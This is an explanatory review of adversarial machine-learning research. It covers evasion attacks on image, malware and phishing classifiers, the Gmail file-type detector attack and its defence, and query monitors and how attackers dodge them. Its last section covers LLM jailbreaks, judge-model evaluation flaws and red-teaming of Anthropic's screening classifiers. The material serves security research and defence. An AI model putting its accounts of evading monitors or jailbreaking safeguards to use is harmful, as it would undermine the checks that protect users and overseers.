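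*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), sorts 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by what they assume about the attacker. Many assume the attacker has the kind of data the target was trained on, or a model trained on such data. Suya and colleagues found no attack designed for an attacker with plenty of related data from other sources, although they consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice. Only one attack was designed for a service that returns scores for just the few most likely classes, as many commercial services do.

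An attack's success depends heavily on how much of the classifier's output the attacker can see. With 10,000 queries, the best attack that used only the predicted class succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that used every class's score nearly always succeeded.

Some papers understated what attackers could do. One introduced an attack that used four substitute networks and needed an average of 1,242 queries to the target classifier, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack, which used no substitutes. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four networks. They first made images that fooled the substitutes, then ran Square Attack only where those images failed against the target. This took an average of 117 queries. The original comparison was unfair to Square Attack, which made the newer attack look like progress, and both of its figures overstated how hard the classifier was to attack.

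Researchers also tend to stop transfer attacks after a fixed number of steps, often 10 or 40. When Suya and colleagues let one attack run longer, its success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80%. A real attacker has good reason to do the same, since the extra steps run on the attacker's own computer, where the target can't detect them.

### When failed attempts are expensive

Papers on black-box attacks usually measure cost by the number of queries, which treats all queries alike. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that security systems do not. Someone can upload thousands of holiday photographs to a social network without any trouble, but may lose the account after a few prohibited images. They therefore count the queries that the classifier flags as bad separately:

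cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Q_total is the total number of queries, and c₀ is the base cost of each. Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each, such as the risk of a suspended account.

Suppose an attacker has a prohibited image and a harmless one, and wants to find the point between them where the filter changes its answer. With 1,000 possible steps, a binary search takes about 10 queries, of which the filter flags about 5. Moving one step at a time from the harmless end takes up to 1,000 queries, but the filter flags only the last one. If each query costs 1 (c₀) and each flagged query costs an extra 1,000 (c_flagged), the binary search costs 5,010 and the slow search at most 2,000. If flagged queries cost nothing extra, the slow search costs up to 100 times as much as the binary search.

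Debenedetti and colleagues found that filters would flag at least half of the queries in existing attacks. They redesigned the attacks and reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, the redesigned attack needed 79 flagged queries instead of 172, but 311 queries in total instead of 225. If a platform blocks an account after seven violations, evading the filter with one image would take 12 accounts instead of 25. For changes measured by the ℓ2 norm, the attacks with the fewest flagged queries needed hundreds of times more queries in total, and Debenedetti and colleagues think they are probably impractical.

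An attack that succeeds after a few hundred queries can be less of a threat to a monitored service than its query count suggests. Monitoring doesn't help against an attacker who has a private copy of the classifier.

### Stop signs and real cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks that use stickers to hide a traffic sign from a car's camera. They developed the stickers on two public detection models and tried them on four popular cars from 2023 and 2024. Two of the cars recognized stop signs and three recognized speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack, model, sign and car. They did three test drives for each combination.

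The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both against the same car's stop sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers transferred the attacks between research models. The success rates in the original papers did not predict which attacks would work. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, never succeeded, while the attack with the lowest, 18.9%, accounted for one of the two successful combinations.

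Wang and colleagues suggest that one major reason is memory. Three of the cars remembered a sign they had seen for one second, even if it then disappeared for a minute, until they had driven past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work the whole time the car approaches. To create a fake sign, it has to work only once. If the approach has m separate moments and the attack works with probability x at each, then

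P(hiding succeeds) = xᵐ

P(fake sign succeeds) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and a fake sign succeeds 97% of the time. The formulas hold only if the moments are independent, which is doubtful because a sticker that works in one video frame will probably work in the next.

The car tests also fit this explanation poorly. No attack worked on the one car that showed no such memory, and both successful attacks were on a car that had it. The stickers may just have transferred poorly to the cars' unknown models. The formulas are still a good reason to worry more about fake signs, which Wang and colleagues did not test on the cars.

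The tests took place at 5 miles per hour on a rooftop car park in sunny weather. Wang and colleagues had to recreate the attacks because the original researchers had not released their code. Earlier, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had reported signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's system in real driving. The evidence supports the claim that such attacks can work on a particular car, but not that stickers developed on a public model will work on most cars. An attacker who rents the same type of car as the victim's could try different stickers until one works.

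### More papers on attacks than on defences

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) argues that researchers have too little incentive to work on defences. Zhang classified the papers cited by 16 systematizations and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 (189 to 90) among papers from security conferences and journals, and 1.12 to 1 among those from AI venues. Three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, had slightly more defence papers than attack papers.

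One explanation in the paper is that an attack has to work only once, while a defence has to work across many models and datasets and keep the system accurate and fast. This difference is real, and an attack paper can soundly claim that its attack fooled one system, but that result doesn't show that similar systems are easy to fool.

The counts are much weaker evidence than the argument because they depend heavily on which surveys Zhang included. The survey of black-box attacks by Suya and colleagues contributed 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while one on certified robustness contributed 19 and 162. The ratio of attack to defence papers across all 16 surveys is 1.40, counting a paper once for each survey that cites it. Without the black-box survey it would be 1.10, and without the one on certified robustness it would be 1.92.

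How papers are labelled also affects the result. A paper that breaks a defence counts as an attack, even though it helps people build better defences. Tools that protect people from face recognition also count as attacks, because they work by fooling a classifier. Companies may not publish the defences they use. Zhang acknowledges that the figures reflect how surveys present the field rather than everything it produces. Zhang does not call for fewer attack papers or propose specific incentives.

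### The case for assuming the worst

The traditional reply to complaints about unrealistic attacks is that a defender has to plan for the worst case, and that attacks only get better. The history of black-box attacks supports the second point. The first attack that used only the predicted class needed over 100,000 queries, and later ones reduced this by a factor of 10 to 1,000. A defender who had dismissed the first attack for needing too many queries would soon have been wrong. In the poisoning tests, too, only the newest attack still worked on CIFAR-10.

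Testing against weak attacks also makes defences look better than they are. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 defences against backdoors, found that researchers had tested the vast majority only against outdated attacks in which the attacker also controls the training labels. Selected defences did much worse on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks designed to defeat them. The usual advice to test defences against the strongest attacker in the threat model therefore still holds, even if no such attacker has appeared yet.

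A company choosing protections has to consider how likely an attack is, because protecting against an unlikely attacker can make a model less accurate. Krum, a rule for combining updates in federated learning, was meant to withstand a large share of compromised devices. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, it reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 86.6% to 46.9%, while norm bounding left it at 86.6%. For a keyboard app with a billion users, Krum would be worth considering only if an attacker could plausibly take over many millions of phones.

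## How are deployed classifiers attacked, and what protects them?

Companies need to know what attackers do to deployed classifiers to judge how likely an attack is, but little of this information is public. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes an August 2022 search of a database of over 1,600 reported AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two reports, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Four of the paper's six authors worked at technology or security companies, so they could also use evidence that outsiders rarely see.

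### Blurred logos and cropped pages

A phishing page imitates a company's website to steal passwords. One security company detects such pages with a group of image classifiers that look for logos and login forms, and its analysts check the pages the system is uncertain about. In July 2022, the system flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two members of the team reviewed about 4,600 of them, stopping when they found 100 that might be deliberate evasion.

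The tricks on these pages were simple, and none required computing a gradient. The most common were a company name in altered lettering (25 pages), a blurred logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages left out the company's name, and some pages misspelled words such as "password". Phishers have used similar methods for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove how these pages were made. Their sample also contains only pages the detector was uncertain about, so the analysts would never have seen a page that made it confidently wrong, which is what a strong gradient-based attack is designed to produce. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones.

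Simple methods also did well in two contests. In 2020, contestants had to get 50 malicious programs past a set of malware detectors. The best detector stopped 77% of the malware submitted, but the winning team got all 50 programs past every detector by hiding each one inside another program. In 2021, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page, and the organizers ranked them by how few queries they used.

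| Rank | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The third-placed contestant, working alone, finished a month before the winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky. The fourth team probably automated its search, so it may have done the least work despite using 31 times as many queries as the winners. Nobody recorded how many hours each team worked, and the winners said they had waited to see what others achieved, so the dates are only a rough guide to effort. They still show that a query count can be a poor measure of the effort an attack takes.

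### Four layers at Facebook

Papers on evading spam filters often assume a single classifier that reads a message and reveals its decision. Facebook's defence, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has four layers:

1. *Automation.* Is a script or bot performing the action? This layer also blocks attackers who send many test queries in a short time.
2. *Access.* Did the user obtain the account legitimately, or is it fake or stolen?
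3. *Activity.* Does the account behave like a spammer's, for example by posting unusually fast?
4. *Application.* Does the content itself break the rules?

The image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack belong to the fourth layer. A spammer has to get past all four, and usually cannot tell which one blocked a post. Facebook may also delay its response or react differently to the same post another time. The layers share information, so Facebook may reduce how much an account can post if it looks slightly suspicious.

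Spammers earn very little from each post, so they have to post a lot, which makes them easier to detect. Someone who needs to get only one image through can behave like an ordinary user, so the first three layers give much less protection against them. The description includes no figures on how much each layer stops.

In a public exchange in 2022, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that many existing attacks already got past detectors, so adversarial examples were not a priority. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if somebody used them at scale. Battista Biggio, whose work on evasion helped found the field, replied that the research was still useful because it shows that classifiers do not learn what people expect. Apruzzese and colleagues think both had a point, since Berlin was talking about mass attacks and most research papers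 are about careful, individual ones.

They also reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% considered only deep learning, 63% used images, and just 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% included experiments on real systems, and 27% did not mention costs. Papers also defined basic terms differently, so one paper's "gray-box" attacker knew as much as another's "white-box" attacker.

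To address these gaps, they recommend that researchers state what the attacker knows about every part of a system and estimate the costs to attacker and defender, including people's time. Companies should give researchers better access to real systems. Researchers should also publish their code, and colleagues should treat mistakes in it as something to learn from, so that people are less afraid to share it.

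### Attacks on commercial products

In 2019, researchers showed that they could get malware past Cylance, an antivirus product that uses machine learning, by adding text that the product associated with trusted software. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) points out that this is the good word attack that Lowd and Meek had described for spam filters 14 years earlier. Antivirus software runs on customers' computers, so anyone who installs it can reverse-engineer it.

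The other well-known case from 2019 involved Proofpoint's spam filter, which wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it scanned. Researchers sent many emails, collected the scores, trained a copy of the filter and used the copy to design messages that evaded the original. Raff and colleagues consider the risk low because the product had other checks that the researchers did not attack. Their source for this is Proofpoint's own response, so the claim deserves some caution.

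Researchers carried out both of those attacks, but criminals have also fooled classifiers. In China, fraudsters used photographs of other people and a deepfake app to get past the tax authorities' face-recognition system, and then issued fake invoices worth $77 million. They used a modified phone that fed the images directly to the software, bypassing its camera. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as closer to brute force than to the attacks in research papers. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) mentions further cases, including one in which attackers poisoned the malware detection of VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, so that it flagged harmless files.

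### What practitioners know about the risk

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organizations, most of them in sensitive fields such as health care, banking and cybersecurity. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. When asked which attack would harm them most, ten named poisoning and two named adversarial examples. One security analyst called attacks on machine learning "futuristic" compared with phishing and ordinary malware. Six organizations were ready to assign staff to securing their machine learning systems. Many security analysts assumed that software libraries such as TensorFlow already protected against these attacks.

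*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. Some had experienced evasion or poisoning, but they were more worried about ordinary security problems such as access control. Only 28.7% said they knew about machine learning security, and those who did tended to rate the attacks as more relevant. Organizations that had been targeted, or expected to be, had more protections. Some respondents came from online communities, including one for users of a robustness-testing tool, so the sample may know more about the subject than practitioners in general.

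Mink and colleagues asked why companies do so little. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through a freelancing website and interviewed them without saying in advance that the subject was security. Nearly half had never heard of attacks on machine learning, and only one had ever implemented a defence. A participant who worked in military intelligence said that such attacks were common there, but that to many engineers they sounded "like a boogeyman". The participants' employers trained them on passwords and phishing but not on attacks on models. Research papers were hard to follow and seldom came with usable software. It was often unclear whether the machine learning team or the security team was responsible.

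The study included 21 people, which is enough to identify obstacles but too few to measure how common they are. Its explanation fits other work. For example, according to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), a study by Boenisch and colleagues attributed low awareness to companies putting functionality before security.

These answers show that many companies have never examined the risk of adversarial examples, so it is hard to argue that companies ignore the risk because they found it small. The shortage of reported incidents is also less reassuring, because none of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks.

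### How 13 bytes could misdirect Gmail

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found a case where computing gradients did help. Running every malware scanner on every email attachment would be too slow and expensive for Gmail, so it checks attachments in stages:

1. A fast scan looks for signs of known malware.
2. One or more file-type detectors decide what kind of file it is.
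3. A scanner specialized in that type, such as PDF documents, examines the file closely.

One second-stage detector was Magika, a neural network that distinguishes 113 file types. It reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, from the beginning, middle and end. Google adopted it because it identified ordinary files more accurately than older tools, so 11% more files reached specialized scanners.

Magika was a weak point because an attacker who fooled it could keep a malicious PDF from ever reaching the PDF scanner. If the PDF scanner catches 99% of malicious PDFs and the wrong scanner catches 10%, an attacker who can misdirect 90% of the files lowers the share caught to 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 10%, or about 19%. At Facebook, by contrast, a post that gets past one layer still has to get past the others.

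Magika was also easy to study. Google had published the trained network, and Gmail used the same one, so an attacker could compute its gradients without querying Gmail. Its developers had never claimed that it could resist attack, and they had invited people to send adversarial examples.

Nasr and colleagues first allowed changes to any byte, even if this broke the file. Changing five bytes made Magika misclassify the file about 90% of the time. They then changed only bytes the file didn't need, such as those in comments, so that it would still open and work. With this restriction, changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases across seven common file types, and with more changes the attack always succeeded.

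The 90% is the rate at which Magika misidentified files, and the share of malware that would have reached an inbox is unknown. To test the whole system, the researchers got Gmail's permission to send a malicious PDF to their own account, and it arrived. They had chosen a PDF that popular virus scanners did not recognize, and had to get around Gmail's simpler file-type checks, partly by renaming the file in a way that would prevent some computers from opening it. The test proves that the attack was possible, but one file is not enough to estimate how often it would have worked. There is no sign that criminals used it.

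### A secret key for the file-type detector

The researchers then looked for a defence that would leave the public version of Magika available. They assumed attackers would train their own copies of Gmail's private version and try a transfer attack with changes that fooled all the copies.

| Change to Gmail's version | Benefit | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train it again from a different random start | With 10 bytes changed, success falls from 90% to 35% | Attackers can train several copies |
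| Read slightly different parts of the file | Attacks transfer less often | With enough copies, success rises above 90% |
| Adversarial training | Resists changes up to the size used in training | Larger changes nearly always work, and accuracy on ordinary files falls from 99% to 97%, or below 90% for the strongest version |
| Scramble the bytes with a secret key | With 50 bytes changed, success is only 20% | Attackers can steal the key, send many queries or change more bytes |

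Gmail adopted the last of these. Before passing a file to the network, the software divides the 1,536 bytes into blocks of 16 and scrambles each block with one round of AES, a standard encryption method, using a secret key. The network learns to recognize file types from the scrambled bytes. Attackers can train copies with their own keys, but each key produces a different network, and changes that fool one seldom fool another. The 20% figure is for an attacker who trained 512 copies. Accuracy dropped noticeably when the researchers added more rounds, and full encryption, which uses many, would hide the patterns the network needs. One round takes less than a microsecond per file.

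The fall from 90% at 13 bytes to 20% at 50 bytes is a large improvement, but Nasr and colleagues warn against taking byte counts too literally. A file is malware if it does something harmful, however many of its bytes have changed. A hundred altered bytes in a comment are no more noticeable than ten. Most common file formats have room for more than 1,000 free bytes near the beginning, so an attacker can use far more than 50. The count is still useful for comparing defences tested in the same way, and a very low one suggests that a classifier is fragile.

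### The case for protecting the system

Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers focus too much on the model. All 31 defences against evasion in a widely used software toolbox either change the model or filter its inputs. Referees expect such a defence to withstand an attacker with unlimited access, but attack papers rarely have to explain how anyone would get that access. In one paper, a hospital employee evades a detector that flags suspicious access to patient records. The attacker needs full knowledge of the detector and much of a weekly log of about 82,000 accesses, and anyone with that much access could probably bypass the detector.

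Raff and colleagues make a similar case from costs. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary classifier, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. They assume that attacks always fool the ordinary classifier, while the robust one gets attacked inputs wrong no more often than other inputs. Leaving aside the cost of training, the robust classifier is then worthwhile if

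(p · cₐ) / ((1 − p) · cₙ) > z / (A − z)

This is Goodfellow's rule for choosing between classifiers, with costs added. If both kinds of error cost the same, it simplifies to z < A · p. When the ordinary classifier is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust one must be at least 94.05% accurate to be the better choice. If the robust classifier is five percentage points less accurate and only one input in 1,000 is an attack, a successful attack must cost about 56 times as much as an ordinary error. That ratio is plausible for a bank that cannot recover stolen money, but not for a website that sorts holiday photographs.

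The rule is sound, but few companies know p. Raff and colleagues themselves rely on judgment to estimate which attacks are likely. The share of attacks also depends on how well the attacks work, because criminals repeat what succeeds. Raff and colleagues accept this and expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies close off easier routes. They therefore advise companies to plan for robust models in the long term and rely mainly on other protections in the meantime.

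An attacker without a copy of the classifier usually has to send many similar inputs, which a service can notice. Eykholt and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier 100 times with PGD and 100 times with Square Attack, and every attempt eventually succeeded. They added a monitor that compared each query with the previous 50 and raised an alarm if it was too similar to any of them. With the monitor, only 7 of the PGD attempts and 13 of the Square Attack attempts succeeded before an alarm. The monitor raised no false alarms on three collections of ordinary images and voice commands.

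An attacker who knows about the monitor can send unrelated images between attempts. With 35 rounds of these after each attempt, successes rose to 25 and 23, and with more rounds they reached almost 100%. The extra images make an attack slower and more expensive, and an attacker who misjudges the monitor's memory is detected. Monitoring does not help against someone who trains a copy of the classifier with ordinary-looking queries, and it would not have stopped the attack on Magika, since the attacker could do nearly all the work offline.

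**Human review.** Companies can have people check a random sample of decisions, which also gives an estimate of p. If reviewers can recognize attacks and find none in 3,000 random decisions, they can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.1% of all decisions. People can also approve new training data before a model learns from it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned directly from Twitter users in 2016 and was soon posting racist messages, which a simple review might have prevented.

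**Retraining and data checks.** Raff and colleagues suggest retraining every few months so that attacks developed on an old version stop working. The Gmail experiments only partly support this, because a retrained Magika resisted most attacks developed on one copy but not attacks developed on many copies. Raff and colleagues also recommend digitally signing training examples and their labels to guard against poisoning, so that later changes can be detected. Signatures do not help if an example was already malicious when the company collected it.

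A service can restrict its use by requiring a credit card or a registered device before it answers queries. The Chinese tax authorities could have asked for fingerprints or in-person registration in addition to facial recognition. Such requirements also inconvenience honest users, so they are more practical for issuing tax invoices than for email.

### Which secrets are safe to rely on?

Several of these protections work better if attackers know little about them, which seems to conflict with Kerckhoffs' principle that only the key should be secret. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence against attackers with limited knowledge can still be valuable, because most real attackers have limited knowledge. One of their referees replied that a defence that withstands attackers who can only send queries differs from one that works only because nobody knows what it does.

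The Gmail experiments illustrate this difference. Which parts of the file the classifier reads is a poor secret, because an attacker can send test files and work out from the answers which parts matter. The encryption key is a better secret. The researchers have published the code for their defence, and attackers in their tests knew everything about the method except the key and the private model. But the key is still harder to replace than Carlini and colleagues would like, because the network has learned to read files scrambled with that key, and a new key requires a new network.

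Facebook's refusal to reveal which layer blocked a post is also reasonably effective, because a spammer can read about all four layers and still not learn which one blocked the post. Proofpoint instead printed its scores in every email. Removing them would have made the filter much harder to copy, with no change to the classifier.

The model's own robustness still matters. Raff and colleagues recommend robust models for governments, banks, companies that supply models to others, and products that customers can take apart, such as Cylance's. In most other cases, they consider attacks that rely on full knowledge of a model impractical, because someone with that knowledge could usually do more damage in an easier way. Gmail was an exception because Google had given away the model it used, Magika. Nasr and colleagues aimed to make Magika hard enough to fool that doing so would no longer be the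 easiest way past Gmail's malware scanners.

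## Do these criticisms carry over to language models?

Unlike a classifier, a chatbot writes free text, and most questions have many acceptable answers. Its developer wants it never to give certain answers, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets the chatbot to give one anyway. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and some also use learned classifiers to screen what users send and what the chatbot writes. These classifiers do much the same job as a spam filter, but an attacker must both get past them and get an answer accurate enough to use.

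### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

In 2025, Rando, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that research on language models risks another decade without meaningful progress. The 2026 version is titled *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (LLM stands for large language model). Two of its four authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had helped break many of the image defences described earlier. Carlini and Javier Rando now work at Anthropic, which built the screening classifiers discussed below.

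**Defining the problem.** "Harmful" has no formal definition, and people without expert knowledge cannot tell whether instructions for building a bomb would work. There is also no obvious equivalent of the budget ε. An attack on a cat picture is interesting only if the picture still shows a cat, so the attacker has to stay close to the original. Weapon instructions are unacceptable whatever the user typed, so this constraint doesn't apply to prompts. Making a model forget something can be just as hard to define. A model has forgotten a single training example if nobody could distinguish it from a model that never saw the example. Removing "dangerous knowledge of biology" has no such definition, and it may also remove knowledge that biologists need.

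**Solving it.** Text cannot be changed in small steps as pixels can, so PGD does not carry over directly, and a search has to try combinations of words. Rando and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which human experts found better jailbreaks than automated searches did. Adversarial training on images generates new, nearly worst-case examples as it goes, but chatbot developers mostly have to train on jailbreaks they already know. (Automated attackers may catch up, since language models have become better at breaking image defences in *AutoAdvExBench*.)

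Researchers usually use another language model, called a judge, to decide whether a chatbot's answers are harmful. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 harmful answers in a test and the judge flags 80 of them. A defence that runs the same judge on every answer will block those 80. When the researchers then apply the judge to the remaining answers, it flags none of them, so the defence gets a perfect score although 20 harmful answers got through. Rando and colleagues describe this as the extreme case. A defence whose filter only resembles the judge has the same problem to a lesser degree.

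These difficulties affect some kinds of attack more than others. When an attacker tries to make an AI agent do something its user never asked for, such as sending an email, researchers can check whether the agent did it. The position paper acknowledges that success is often clear in such cases.

### Has there been no progress?

One of the four alternative views that Rando and colleagues discuss is that the field has moved on from toy problems. Gilmer and colleagues had complained that research on small pixel changes did not match any real attacker, whereas research on jailbreaks studies attackers who can type whatever they like. Studying more realistic attackers is a good reason to accept harder problems, but it does not make the results easier to measure.

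Others argue that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples. An image classifier must recognize guacamole when it is there and never report it in a picture of a cat, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid ever producing certain content. The counterargument is that the same knowledge can be expressed in so many ways that it is hard to define that content or check that the chatbot never produces it.

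A third view is that several layers of protection may reduce the risk enough, much as they do at Facebook. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers protect users, but point out that outsiders cannot properly test a complicated, secret system.

Finally, newer models seem harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that this may be true of typical attacks, but that the worst case has barely improved. Tests of leading models by the UK's AI Security Institute partly support both views. According to the UK government, the time the institute's testers needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, but they could still get around the protections of every system they tested. If making attacks slower counts as progress, the 2026 title is too strong. The paper's text is more careful and says only that research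 "may be failing" to make progress.

It mainly advises authors to state which of two purposes their work serves. A paper about real-world security can usefully show that a chatbot gives out dangerous information, even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. A paper aimed at scientific understanding should pick a precise problem, as researchers did with ℓp budgets, so that others can compare results and build on them. Gilmer and colleagues asked for a similar separation in 2018.

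### Slurs and hidden keys

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) suggests two such precise problems. One is to test whether an attack can make a model use slurs, because detecting a slur is much easier than judging harm. The other is to train a model to withhold a key unless the input contains a secret phrase. An attack succeeds if the key appears in the answer, so no judge is needed.

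The hidden key also replaces a sanity check used with images, which is to remove the limit on how much the attacker can change the input. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without any limit, and researchers cannot tell whether the model is robust or the attack is weak. With the hidden key, they know that a successful input exists. This works only if a search has some chance of finding that input, because a long random password would defeat good and bad attacks alike.

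Schwinn and colleagues also recommend reporting different kinds of harm separately. Some benchmarks count copying protected text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Those models get lower robustness scores because of a design choice, even if no attack changes their behavior. Schwinn and colleagues also want academics to work mainly with open models and shared leaderboards, and companies to keep fixed versions available for research. That would help with the missing version numbers that *Chasing Shadows* found in most papers.

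The obvious objection is that success on simple problems may not carry over to real ones. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that automated attacks have missed easy ways past leading chatbots that people then found. They present their proposal as an addition to work on real systems, so it is compatible with the advice of Rando and colleagues. The two groups differ mainly in emphasis, since Schwinn and colleagues want academics to spend less effort on breaking the newest commercial models.

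They also expected that few researchers would re-test other people's defences, because language models are expensive to run and attacks on them are inefficient. This was too pessimistic. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites another 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks broke most of twelve published language-model defences that had been reported as strong.

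### Risk for a given amount of compute

*Risk Under Pressure* keeps the realistic goal of jailbreaking but changes how researchers report the result. Papers usually give an attack's success rate after a fixed number of attempts, although one attempt may take many times more computation than another. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the success rate against the computation used:

1. Take a set of harmful requests and run the attack on each one, allowing up to ten attempts. A judge model decides after each attempt whether it succeeded.
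2. Estimate the arithmetic operations in each attempt. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 2NL operations, so 300 tokens on a model with 8 billion parameters take 4.8 trillion. Computing gradients or running a second model to write the attack adds to this.
3. For each limit λ on the number of attempts, calculate the share of requests on which the attack succeeded and the average computation per request.
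4. Plot the first number against the second.

If there are n requests, tᵢ is the attempt at which the attack succeeds on request i (or the last one allowed, if it never does), and c(t) is the computation used by attempt t, then

risk(λ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1{ attack i succeeds within λ attempts }

compute(λ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σₜ c(t), with t running from 1 to the smaller of λ and tᵢ

Suppose an attack is tried on four requests, and each attempt takes 10 trillion operations. The attack succeeds on the first attempt for one request, the second for another and the fourth for a third, and it never succeeds for the remaining request.

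| Attempts allowed | Risk | Average compute per request (trillions of operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10 |
| 2 | 50% | 17.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 22.5 |
| 4 | 75% | 27.5 |

The height of the curve at each point is the risk from an attacker who uses that much compute. If one model's curve lies to the right of another's, the attacker needs more compute to achieve the same success. Where the curve is flat, continuing the same attack gains nothing. Ehghaghi and colleagues summarize the curve by the compute at which risk first reaches 50%, here 17.5 trillion operations.

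In their results, how much a larger model helped depended on the type of attack. For a gradient-based attack, the computation needed to reach 50% risk rose from 20 trillion operations on a model with half a billion parameters to 400 trillion on a version with 7 billion. For an attack that needs much less computation, it rose only from 8 to 23 trillion. An attacker can choose the second attack, so the 400 trillion figure greatly overstates the larger model's protection. Safety training did not always help. One model never reached 50% risk under the gradient-based attack, but a version with extra safety training reached it at 189 trillion operations.

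The absolute figures need more caution. The paper's own formula implies that a single check by its judge model would take about 32 trillion operations, which is more than some of the reported totals, so the accounting seems inconsistent. The amounts are also too small to deter anyone. The longest test runs took ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or three minutes per request. Counting operations leaves out the time people spend designing attacks, which may be the largest part of the effort when the best attacks come from experts. The experiments covered only open models with up to 8 billion parameters and included no adaptive attacks. The method is therefore most useful for comparing models under the same attack.

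### Screening a chatbot's conversations

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of the classifiers that screen its chatbot, Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company builds them. The developers write a "constitution", a list of rules about what is allowed and forbidden. A language model then generates many examples of both, and the developers train two classifiers on them. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the chatbot's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through.

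The main test was red teaming, in which people try to break a system on its developer's behalf. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a *universal* jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a dangerous field. A universal jailbreak matters more than one bad answer because making a weapon takes many steps. The 183 active participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, and nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

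But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version that raised Claude's refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In the paper, they tested this version only with automatically generated jailbreaks, whose success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The thousands of hours of human testing were therefore evidence only about the prototype, which refused too much ordinary traffic to be usable.

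Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, reports on a public test in February 2025 in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got all eight answers, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. All four succeeded in the last two days of the seven-day test.

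In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare the 2025 design with three successors. They count an attack as a serious vulnerability if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Running cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
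| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for what it flags | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

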